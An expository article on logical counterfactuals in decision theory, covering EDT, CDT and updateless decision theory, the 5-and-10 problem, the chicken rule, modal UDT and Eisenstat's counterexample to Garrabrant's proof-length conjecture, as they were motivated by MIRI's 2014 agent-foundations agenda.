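# Logical counterfactuals: what would follow if a deterministic algorithm chose differently

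## The question, and how MIRI posed it in 2014

Suppose a deterministic computer program must pick either a red envelope or a blue one. Its code and input determine its choice, so it picks the same envelope every time it runs on that input. Suppose it picks red. A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would be true if an algorithm had an output that it does not have, such as what would have followed had this program picked blue. The topic belongs to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice a good one.

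Programs that choose seem to need such claims. The obvious design computes what would happen under each option and returns the one with the best result. For the blue envelope, the program must compute what would happen if it picked blue, which it never does. Ordinary counterfactuals also start from something false, but they describe worlds that could have existed. A glass that fell might have stayed on the table, and we can describe that world without contradiction. What a fixed program returns on a fixed input is a matter of calculation, like the product of 7 and 8, so a world in which this code returns "blue" is one in which a correct calculation has a different result. Philosophers call any counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a *counterpossible*. We could coherently imagine different code, or a hardware fault that flips the output, but the program has to evaluate what would happen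 if this same code, running correctly, returned "blue".

The program normally cannot predict what it will return until it finishes, so it can treat both options as open and start comparing them. This does not explain what would make one answer about the blue envelope right and another wrong.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, listed this as an open technical problem in its 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. The same two researchers devoted a paper to it, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), which MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced on 16 December as the second of six papers. They wanted to define a process that takes a description of an environment and an agent inside it, and identifies the best action open to that agent. Nobody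 could run such a process, and they did not intend anyone to. They took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible games. That tree is far too large to build, but programmers can use the description to understand what a practical chess program approximates.

### Conditioning on the act

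Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by the outcome one would expect on learning that the agent takes it. This expectation is calculated from conditional probabilities. The probability of a state S given an act A is P(S and A) divided by P(A), which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes, is defined only when P(A) is not zero. In a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate description assigns probability zero to every act the agent will not take, so EDT cannot evaluate choosing the blue envelope.

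Adding a little randomness removes the division by zero but creates another problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent should conclude that radiation has corrupted it, and it would pay a lot to be reset. EDT counts that expense against the best action and may rank the poor one first. The correlation is real, but it concerns what could cause the action, and an agent making a choice wants to know what the action would lead to.

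The same confusion can cost an agent money even when no probability is zero. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail case, a trading agent assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. On receiving the demand, an agent that follows EDT reasons that paying means no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million. It therefore pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. An agent disposed to pay gets the demand in 99.6% of cases and loses about $100 million on average, while one disposed to refuse loses $150 million in 0.4% of cases, an average of $0.6 million.

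### Changing the act and holding the rest fixed

Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it would physically cause, holding fixed whatever it does not cause. Soares and Fallenstein use the version built on Judea Pearl's causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. One cuts the arrows leading into the node for the agent's action, sets that node to the act being rated and follows the arrows out. No arrow runs from payment to scandal, so the agent keeps its $100 million.

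The trouble shows up when two copies of one program meet. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects, and the payoffs, with the row player's first, are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players are the same deterministic program, and both know this but can't communicate. Neither player's action causes the other's, so CDT assigns a fixed probability p to the other player cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p, and defection is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defection is worth 1 more whatever p is, so both copies defect and each gets 1.

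We can now reason about the program that both players run. Both do whatever it returns. If it returns "cooperate", each gets 2, and if it returns "defect", each gets 1, so it should return "cooperate". The two cells in which the players act differently are irrelevant because no run of the program could produce them.

Many decision theorists still defend defection, and their argument is a serious one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it using psychological twins. My cooperating is good evidence that my twin cooperates, but I have no contact with my twin, and I am better off defecting whatever my twin does. On this view, a good decision aims to bring about good outcomes, not to provide evidence of them. The same reasoning supports the usual answer to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it foresaw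 that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would also take an open box holding $1,000. The money is already there or not, so taking both boxes gains you $1,000 either way. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, EDT recommends taking one box, because the expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. Defenders of two-boxing grant that one-boxers end up richer, but reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also grant that it would be rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition beforehand.

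Most of the decision theorists surveyed agree with them. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post on a poll by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, reports that of 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured taking two boxes and 21% favoured taking one, compared with 39% and 31% of philosophers generally. The poll did not ask about the dilemma between copies. Not all two-boxers accept the usual argument. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject its main premise, the causal dominance principle, and defend two-boxing on other grounds.

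Soares and Fallenstein also concede that if someone could reprogram one copy after the copying and before the game, that copy should defect. Their claim concerns a programmer writing a program that will play against itself, and the program when it chooses.

Both camps need a counterfactual. Howard Sobel argues that even with an infallible predictor, someone who took one box would have done better by taking both. Suppose the chooser is a program and the predictor ran its code. Sobel's claim then describes a world in which the same code returned "one" when the predictor ran it and "both" when the program made its choice. CDT's defenders accept that world because they vary the physical act and hold fixed everything it does not cause, while their critics want to vary the code's output everywhere it runs. Both worlds are impossible, and the disagreement is largely about which one a chooser should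 consider.

### Varying the output of the algorithm

Wei Dai outlined the second way of reasoning before MIRI's agenda, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai considers an AI with source code S and input X, and what would follow if S returned Y instead of Z. Any program that calls S as a subroutine would receive Y. A program that calls a different but logically equivalent subroutine must also be affected, and so must one whose subroutine always returns the first bit of S's answer. Dai treats the physical world as another program that contains S. The agent picks the output Y with the highest sum of P_Y(E) × U(E) over all the ways E that the world-programs might execute, where U(E) is how good E is and P_Y(E) is the probability of E if S returns Y.

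All the difficulty sits in P_Y. Dai handed it to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

The proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), after its other main idea, that an agent should choose a policy, a rule from observations to actions, before taking the observations into account. Suppose a researcher who can read an agent's code is considering releasing a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that adopts a policy of refusing never faces the demand.

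An agent that chooses policies still needs the other idea. Suppose the researcher works from a copy of the agent's original code, stolen earlier. The agent's present choice of policy has no causal effect on what that old copy does in the researcher's analysis, so CDT recommends paying even when it compares policies. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent has to treat the output of its algorithm as determining both its own choice and what the copy does. Yudkowsky and Soares later built functional decision theory on the same idea.

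### The two problems, and why MIRI cared

The agenda states two technical problems under decision theory. The general one, "Theory of Counterfactuals", is to find a theory of counterfactual reasoning that can be used to specify a procedure that always identifies the best available action, given an agent, an environment and a set of preferences. The narrower one, "Logical Counterfactuals", concerns a counterfactual in which a deterministic decision procedure selects a different action from its actual one. Soares and Fallenstein ask, "What are the implications of this counterfactual on other algorithms?" They also ask whether there is a satisfactory way to formalize it. They thought the general theory would probably need an answer to the narrower problem.

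MIRI's interest in the question was indirectly practical. Causal reasoning seemed powerful enough to support systems smarter than people, but systems that relied on it might systematically act badly even with the right goals. The problem is clearest with copies of a program, but a similar one arises whenever someone predicts an agent's behavior from knowledge of how it works. MIRI's example is an AI whose programmers might predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

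Soares and Fallenstein argue that even a system clever enough to notice this fault would only partly repair it. A CDT agent that expects someone to copy it and then set the copies against each other will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the rewrite causes both copies to cooperate, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If it gets the same opportunity just after the copying, it will decline, because its own rewrite no longer causes the other copy's. The agent therefore protects itself against problems that begin after the rewrite, but not against those already under way, including any set up by someone who has its old source code.

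I find that argument more convincing than the broader premise that we must define the ideal before we can trust an approximation, if only because MIRI admits in the agenda that application has often come before theory.

### A graph with a node for the algorithm

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes two attempts to make UDT precise. The first keeps Pearl's method but changes the diagram. For the game between copies, the diagram has a node for the algorithm, A(), with arrows to the agent's and the opponent's actions, and arrows from both actions to the payoff. The procedure sets the A() node to each policy in turn, works out the effects on the rest of the diagram, and records the expected payoff. It then returns the policy with the highest expected payoff. Setting the node changes both players' actions, so cooperating gives a payoff of 2 and defecting gives 1.

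That works because a person who already knew the answer drew the graph. Nobody has a rule for turning an accurate, molecule-level description of the world into a graph that contains algorithms. CDT has a milder form of this problem, since it too must treat a mass of transistors as a single action. The new graph also requires someone to recognize that two physical processes carry out the same algorithm, even if the opponent's program is in a different programming language or has been deliberately scrambled.

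Finding exact copies would still not be enough. Suppose an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The right diagram presumably has the opponent's action depend on A() and on a separate source of chance. The expected payoff is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting. This case is easy because the opponent's description mentions the agent outright. Other programs correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and some belong to agents who have only a rough model of how it will behave. The graph would have to show which of these programs would change if A() returned something else, and by how much. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), a shorter version of the argument, Soares and Fallenstein say that they lack a notion of how "changing" one logical fact affects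 another. Without that notion, a modeller has to draw the graph from existing intuitions about logical counterfactuals, so the graph cannot supply them.

### Why ordinary logic does not settle it

One way to work out what depends on an algorithm's output is to assume that the algorithm returns a given output and deduce what follows. The second attempt in the 2014 paper does this by searching for formal proofs, which requires some formal setup.

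Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Its theorems include "2 + 2 = 4" and, because programs can be encoded as numbers, facts such as "this program returns red". A sentence is *provable* in PA if a finite chain of permitted steps leads from the axioms to it. Proofs can be encoded as numbers too, so "PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4" is also a sentence of arithmetic, and PA proves that sentence as well.

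By the principle of explosion, anything follows from a contradiction. Once PA proves that the program returns red, it therefore also proves both "if the program returns blue, the payoff is a million dollars" and "if the program returns blue, the payoff is nothing". Robert Stalnaker's well-known philosophical account of counterfactuals doesn't help either. On his account, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in the nearest world where its first part holds, or if there is no such world, so every counterpossible is true.

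People do seem to tell good counterpossibles from bad ones. Soares and Fallenstein give the example that internet cryptography would fail if P = NP, meaning that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Even if someone had proved P ≠ NP, this claim would still sound right, while "if P = NP, cryptography would be unaffected" would sound wrong. Formal implication cannot distinguish the two claims. Soares and Fallenstein were unsure whether a satisfactory general method exists, or even whether the questions are meaningful.

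The last piece of background is Löb's theorem: if PA proves "if S is provable, then S", then PA proves S. For example, if PA proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent PA cannot prove that implication. The theorem matters for a program that acts on proofs about its own behaviour. If PA proves that a proof of some sentence about the program would lead the program to make that sentence true, then PA also proves the sentence.

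## Agents that search for proofs, and the 5-and-10 problem, 2010 to 2014

The idea of using formal proofs to work out what follows from an algorithm's output appeared on LessWrong four years before MIRI's agenda. Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) described a deterministic program that compares its options and picks one without a separate theory of counterfactuals. Slepnev, a programmer who worked on decision theory in his spare time, credited the underlying ideas to Dai, Yudkowsky and another forum member, Vladimir Nesov.

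The setting has two programs. U, the universe, takes no input and returns a utility, a number measuring how good the outcome is. U's code runs A, the agent, which returns an action. A has the source code of both programs. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "A()=a implies U()=u", where a is an action and u a utility. It then returns the action for which it found the largest u.

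In Newcomb's problem, U runs A once to decide whether to fill the closed box and again to work out the payout. U's code alone yields short proofs that taking one box implies a utility of 1,000,000 and that taking both implies 1,000, so the agent takes one box. Nobody has to draw a graph showing where the copies of A are, because the proofs already account for both.

Only one of the two implications has a true "if" part, and a false "if" part implies anything. Slepnev argued that this does no harm. Suppose the agent found proofs of two different utilities for the same action. It could then prove that it does not take that action, and therefore that the action implies a utility higher than any other available. It would then take the action, so its proof system would have proved something false. This cannot happen if the system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, so an agent that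 searches long enough finds exactly one utility for each action.

The weak point is "long enough", since nothing in U specifies how long that is. The comments also included an early warning about false confidence in true implications. If a universe pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, an agent that somehow comes to believe "action 1 implies 1" and "action 2 implies 5" will take action 2 and get 5. Both beliefs are then true, the first because its "if" part is false. Checking whether an agent's implications are true therefore doesn't show whether they are good for making decisions. Slepnev replied that a source of mathematical beliefs could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time".

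### The derivation

In the 5-and-10 problem, the universe pays 5 if the agent takes a $5 note and 10 if it takes a $10 note. The wiki entry *5-and-10* (2026) gives an informal version of what can go wrong: suppose I take the $5; I always go for more money, so the $5 must be the larger sum; so I should take it. This argument is bad as stated, but *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), a MIRI technical report, gives a formal version in which every step is valid.

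The agent in this version has no length limit. It stops searching once it has a proof of some utility for each action. Call the actions *five* and *ten*, and write □S for the arithmetical sentence "PA proves S". Under the right conditions, PA proves each of these lines:

1. A=five → U=5. This follows from U's code.
2. □(A=five → U=5). PA can verify its own proof of line 1.
3. The agent finds the proof mentioned in line 2. *This step needs knowledge of the search order.*
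4. □(A=five) → □(A=five). This is trivial.
5. □(A=five) → □(A≠ten). The agent takes only one action.
6. □(A=five) → □(A=ten → U=0). Anything follows from a false "if" part.
7. □(A=five) → the agent finds the proof that A=ten → U=0. *This step also needs knowledge of the search order.*
8. □(A=five) → A=five. Having found 5 for one action and 0 for the other, the agent takes the $5.
9. A=five. *This is the step that uses Löb's theorem*: line 8 says that if "A=five" is provable then it is true, so it is provable.

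Since PA is sound, the agent does take the $5. This is the *5-and-10 problem*. The sentence "if I take the $10, I get 0" is a *spurious counterfactual*. The agent can prove it, but it holds only because the agent provably does not take the $10, regardless of the payoff for taking it in that universe.

Lines 3 and 7 go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it", which requires facts about the order in which the agent searches. For line 7, PA must prove that the agent would find any proof of "*ten* implies 0" before a proof that *ten* implies something else. No agent can satisfy both conditions for both actions, because the same argument with the actions swapped would then prove A=ten as well, and PA would be inconsistent.

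The wiki entry also describes the reverse problem, in which the agent proves that it will never take the $5, infers that taking it would bring a fortune, and takes it. This can't happen if the proof system is sound, because the agent would be doing what it had proved it would not do. The dangerous spurious counterfactuals are therefore the ones that make the better action look bad.

### How the search order decides the outcome

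To find out which agents fail, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether PA proves any given sentence, so the agent never misses a proof. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether PA proves that the action implies each one, and keeps the first for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action whose kept utility is highest.

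For each action, the agent always keeps either the true utility or the first one it tries. If PA proves a wrong utility for an action, it can combine that with the right one to prove that the agent does not take the action. PA then proves every utility for that action, including the first one the agent tries, which it therefore keeps.

Benson-Tilsen's theorem identifies the action taken for any number of actions. With two, and leaving ties aside, the agent takes the worse action exactly when the first utility tried for the better one is lower than both the true utility of the worse one and the first utility tried for it. Here are three cases for the two notes:

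| First tried for *five* | First tried for *ten* | Kept for *five* | Kept for *ten* | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | *five* |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | *ten* |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 | *ten* |

In the first case, suppose PA proved that the agent does not take the $10. The oracle would then answer yes to 0 for *ten*, so the agent would compare 5 with 0 and leave the $10. PA can formalize this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent leaves the $10. In the second case, the first question about each note is the right one, and the agent compares 5 with 10. In the third case, the same Löbian argument applies to the $5, and the agent takes the $10 because of a spurious counterfactual about the $5. An agent's good choice is therefore no evidence that it evaluated its alternatives properly.

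### A valid proof from someone else

An agent that only checks proofs found by others is no safer than one that searches for them itself. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) made precise a worry that Benja Fallenstein had raised first. In the example, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. Another program, Q, gives the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action yields u while every other action yields at most u, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works the problem out for itself.

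Let X be the sentence "action 1 implies utility 5, and any other action implies utility at most 5". Q searches for a proof of X and gives it to the agent if it finds one. X is provable even though the universe gives utility 10 for other actions. To see why, suppose X has a proof. Q finds it, the agent confirms that it is valid and takes action 1, and the universe gives utility 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because the agent took no other action. So if X is provable, X is true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so X is provable by Löb's theorem, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

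Slepnev imagines that the universe runs a long, complicated calculation before paying the 10. A non-spurious proof about that branch has to work through the calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it and stay short. A search that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs might then reach the spurious one first, even if nobody intended it to. This is a problem for Dai's plan to leave the hard part to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", because guaranteeing that the subroutine returns only valid mathematics would not be enough.

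### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov had found a remedy in April 2011, which he put as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". In December of that year Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, combined it with an oracle. The agent, which uses a proof system such as PA, goes through three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
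2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility that PA proves it implies. If some action has none, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found.

Step 1 is the *chicken rule*. If PA is sound, the rule never fires, because firing would make a theorem of PA false. But including the rule prevents PA from proving that the agent won't take a particular action, and spurious counterfactuals require such a proof.

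Slepnev proves in two lemmas that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The first lemma is that PA proves "one box implies 1,000,000" and "both boxes implies 1,000". Both follow from the code of U, without using the code of A. The second is that PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose PA proved that one box implies 42. With the first lemma, it would then prove that the agent does not take one box. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The same argument rules out every other wrong utility for either action. The agent therefore finds 1,000,000 and 1,000 in step 2 and picks one box in step 3.

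PA cannot prove the second lemma, which depends on PA's soundness. If it could, it could also prove what the agent does, and the argument would fail. Slepnev's proof also works for the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. For players with different programs, Slepnev had only candidate solutions that favoured one outcome in advance, and he had none for players with different payoffs.

Benson-Tilsen later showed that, within his model, an agent that knows only which actions and outcomes are possible is safe only if it first tries, for every action, a utility at least as high as any possible outcome. Otherwise, some possible outcome is better than the lowest first-tried utility. If another action truly yields that outcome, the agent will never choose the action with the lowest first-tried utility, even if that action's true utility is enormous. Trying the maximum first works like the chicken rule.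 If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would keep the maximum for that action and any others PA had ruled out, then take one of them, contradicting PA's proof.

That corollary is a strong result, but it covers only a narrow class of agents, which learn about their options only by asking what PA proves and can vary only the order of their questions.

### What the rule costs

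The most obvious drawback is the need for an oracle, since no computer can decide in general whether PA proves a sentence. Slepnev (2012), in *A model of UDT without proof limits*, describes an agent that does not need one. The agent first finds, for each action, a proof that the action yields some utility. If the longest of these proofs has length L, the agent then searches for proofs shorter than 10^L that it does not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. In simple problems, any spurious proof is long enough that the 10^L limit also allows the second search to find the genuine proof, and therefore a proof that the agent does not take the action. The argument then follows the same steps as before. It fails when spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than genuine ones. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct such a case but had not found one.

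The rule also works by keeping the agent ignorant of itself, which Benson-Tilsen calls unappealing. He adds that it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule.

The chicken rule also doesn't extend cleanly to probabilities. An agent that conditions on "my algorithm follows this policy", instead of searching for proofs, runs into the problem that EDT has with acts of probability zero. The natural counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action whose probability is zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in the framework Paul Christiano and colleagues had developed for probabilities over logical theories, this might only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a quantity above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

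*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that contradictions can still arise in another way. Suppose the agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and a brain scan proves that it will picture 5. If it chose 10 it would picture 10, so assuming that it chooses 10 leads to a contradiction, from which every utility follows. The agent has proved something about a correlate of its choice but nothing directly about the choice. This objection fails against the oracle version, because the two facts about the picture together prove that the agent does not choose 10. The oracle would report that, so the chicken rule would still apply. The post's more general complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the rule blocks one kind of contradiction but provides no way to construct counterfactuals.

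One way to avoid this problem is to replace A in the universe's code with a program that returns *ten*, then run the result to see the payoff. This gives the right answer for the two notes. But, as with the graph that has a node for the algorithm, someone must first find every copy of A. If they miss a rewritten copy, the agent will defect against it even though the two are equivalent. Slepnev and Benson-Tilsen both wanted an agent that finds its copies by deduction.

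### Algorithm 1 and its failures

Algorithm 1 in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* is a proof-based version of UDT with no separate chicken step. It takes descriptions of an environment E and an agent A, a list of outcomes from best to worst, and a list of policies. For each outcome, starting with the best, it goes through the policies and checks whether PA proves "A()=this policy implies E()=this outcome". It returns the first policy for which PA proves this, or the first policy on the list if there is no such policy.

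In the game between copies, the agent's possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The algorithm starts with 3 and finds no proof that either cooperating or defecting yields it, because the copies must make the same choice. It moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating implies 2, and returns "cooperate". The algorithm also does well against the researcher who works from stolen source code. Refusing provably implies that no threat arrives and the agent loses nothing, so the algorithm refuses.

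When the algorithm is itself the agent it evaluates, starting with the best outcome serves the same purpose as the chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) give the fuller argument. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action. PA then also proves that this action implies the best outcome, so the algorithm stops during its first pass. It cannot return the refuted action, because PA would then have proved a falsehood. It therefore returns another action that provably implies the best outcome, and since it takes that action, it gets that outcome. If PA refutes no action, every implication the algorithm finds is genuine. In both cases, the algorithm gets the best outcome that PA can prove to follow from any of its actions.

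That last qualification excludes many cases. PA may have no proof of a definite outcome when chance plays a part, or when other agents are themselves searching for proofs about what the algorithm will do. The need for an oracle worried Soares and Fallenstein less, because they wanted a definition rather than a practical program.

Their more serious worry is that the algorithm can fail when it evaluates some other program. Let the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and let the agent be a program that always returns Low. PA easily proves that this program does not return Med, and therefore that Med implies 3. If the algorithm tries Med before High, it reports Med as the best action available. Trying High first would give the right answer only by luck, since PA also proves that the program does not return High, and so would prove that High implies 3 whatever its real outcome.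 The self-referential argument does not prevent this error, because the output of a program that always returns Low does not depend on proofs about itself. Slepnev had said in 2010 that the method explained only counterfactuals about oneself, and that an agent using it to reason about another agent would "fail miserably".

The agent that runs Algorithm 1 is deterministic, and so is a program with a fixed answer. One could object that the fixed program has no options, so there is no best action for the algorithm to miss. But if the agent does have options, something other than determinism must explain the difference, and the algorithm does not identify it. Soares and Fallenstein take the objection seriously, asking whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent and how complex a program must be to count as one.

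The other failure arises even when the algorithm is choosing for itself. Slepnev devised a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human has only heard that UDT is a powerful predictor. He reasons that it will foresee a 9 and settle for the remaining dollar, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

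Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that better prediction should leave a player worse off. The result involves no spurious counterfactual. The agent can calculate that the human writes 9, and can use that fact to prove that writing 1 earns a dollar and writing anything else earns nothing. Yet the human wrote 9 only because of a belief about how UDT responds to a 9. If UDT refused such a split, a human who understood it might have written 5. Whether the human's number should change when the agent supposes a different output for itself is a question about logical counterfactuals, and proof search keeps the number fixed simply because PA can prove what the human writes.

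## Tests in provability logic and with probabilities, 2014 to 2021

Algorithm 1 needs an oracle, but for many decision problems a program without one can compute exactly what a proof-searching agent would do. The relevant sentences in these problems state only that the agent takes some action, that some outcome occurs, or that PA proves something built from such sentences. *Provability logic*, which again writes □S for "PA proves S", deals with sentences of this kind, and an ordinary program can decide which of them PA proves. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) used this logic to analyse games between programs that cooperate only if they can prove certain formulas. Slepnev's formulation of the proof-searching agent in this logic became known as *modal UDT*.

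Modal UDT searches in the same order as Algorithm 1, from the best outcome down. We can calculate its choice in levels. At level 0, treat PA as inconsistent, so that it proves everything. At each later level, count a sentence as provable if it holds at every earlier level. After finitely many levels the answers stop changing, and the settled answers are the true ones. PA really proves a sentence if the sentence holds at every level. Here is the calculation for the two notes, with an agent that tries *five* before *ten*:

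| Level | Proves "*five* implies $10"? | Proves "*ten* implies $10"? | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | *five* | $5 |
| 1 | no | yes | *ten* | $10 |
| 2 and later | no | yes | *ten* | $10 |

The agent actually takes the $10. It takes the $5 only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent. That does no harm in this example, because the $5 note pays $5 at every level.

### Fair problems and evil ones

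Fallenstein used this setting to ask how well modal UDT can do. A decision problem is *provably extensional*, or fair, if provability logic proves that any two agents taking the same action get the same outcome. The outcome can depend on what the agent does, which may be found by running the agent, but not on how the agent decided. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense if the predictor makes its prediction by running the agent's code.

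Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem there is a finite set of true axioms such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if it searches for proofs in PA plus those axioms. The axioms in the original proof state which outcome each action leads to, which comes close to giving the agent the answer. Fallenstein's *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* contains a more informative version, in which modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory, provided its proof system can prove what the rival would do and what the rival would get. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that a strong enough statement of PA's consistency is sufficient, so the axioms need not mention the problem. In the calculation above, such a statement makes the agent ignore the early levels, where facts about the problem may not have settled yet.

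How strong the statement must be depends on the problem, and no single strength is enough for all of them. The reason is a class of "evil" problems that the LessWrong user drnickbone had found. An evil problem calculates what a particular decision theory would do in that same problem. An agent gets the second-best outcome if it does what the theory would do, and the best outcome otherwise. The problem is fair, since the outcome depends only on the agent's action, but the targeted theory always gets the second-best outcome. Modal UDT with stronger axioms can get the best outcome in the evil problem for a weaker version of itself, but another evil problem targets the stronger version.

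Whether the targeted theory made a mistake depends on which counterfactual one uses. A different program in its place would have done better. But if the theory itself had returned a different action, the calculation inside the problem would have returned that action too, and the agent would still have come second. Fallenstein pointed out that the optimality theorem relies on the first comparison, which replaces one agent with another. The theorem therefore does not show whether modal UDT evaluates its own alternatives correctly.

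The theorem also fails for universes whose outcome depends on what can be proved about the agent instead of on running it. Patrick LaVictoire, then a MIRI researcher, described two of them. The first gives a good outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action *a*, and the second exactly when PA proves that the agent does not take *a*. An agent can win in the first by always taking *a*, or in the second by never taking it, but no modal decision theory wins in both. Such a theory learns about its universe only through what PA proves, and at level 0 every statement counts as provable, so the theory acts the same way in both universes there. That action is wrong for one of them, and one wrong action at level 0 is enough to show that PA does not prove what that universe requires.

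### The counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture

At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant proposed a test for separating genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of "φ implies ψ" is much shorter than any proof of "φ implies not ψ", then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. The idea was that proving a spurious implication usually requires first proving that φ is false. He left "legitimate" undefined, because a definition would have solved much of the original problem, and relied on clear cases such as "if I take both boxes, the closed box is empty". The participants expected the conjecture to fail quickly. When they couldn't find a counterexample, they started calling it the "Trolljecture".

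Sam Eisenstat then found one, which *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* presents in a simplified form. The universe U and the agent A are these programs:

```
U():  if A() = 1 and PA is consistent, return 10
      if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent, return 0
      if A() = 2, return 5

A():  if PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10", return 1
      otherwise, return 2
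```

PA proves that A()=1 implies U()=0, even though PA is consistent and action 1 would therefore seem to be worth 10. The proof works inside PA and starts by supposing the opposite, that A()=1 and U()≠0.

1. PA is consistent, since otherwise action 1 would have returned 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded. PA therefore proves "A()=1 implies U()=10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
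4. If PA also proved "A()=1 implies U()=0", it would prove that U() is both 10 and 0. Since PA is consistent, it does not prove this.
5. Saying that PA does not prove "A()=1 implies U()=0" is the same as saying that PA remains consistent when we add the supposition as an axiom.

So PA plus the supposition proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that. The supposition therefore contradicts PA, and PA proves that A()=1 implies U()=0.

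PA has no proof of the opposite implication, "A()=1 implies U()≠0", so by Garrabrant's test the agent would have got 0 by taking action 1. By the same test, PA would have been inconsistent. This is because, in the calculation in levels, the agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where it gets 0 and PA is inconsistent. At every later level it takes action 2 and gets 5.

The example still works when the opposite implication has a proof. If we limit the length of the proofs that A searches, PA can prove the opposite implication with a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes action 2. That proof is long, while the misleading one stays short.

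*A counterexample* answers the possible objection that our intuitions about such a strange case are worthless by pointing to step 2, which reasons from the agent's action back to the successful search that must have produced it. The inference is valid, but it runs from effect to cause. When Pearl's method sets an action in a causal graph, it cuts the arrows leading into the action to prevent such inferences, but nobody had an equivalent method for proofs.

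*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the conjecture by adding the facts one wants to hold fixed as premises. The premises "PA is consistent" and "A()=1" contradict each other given PA, but there is a very short proof from them that U()=10, which only requires reading the code of U. A proof that U()=0 must use Gödel's theorem and appears to be longer. The revised test therefore gives the intuitive answer here, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to it as well.

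### Probabilities for unproved sentences

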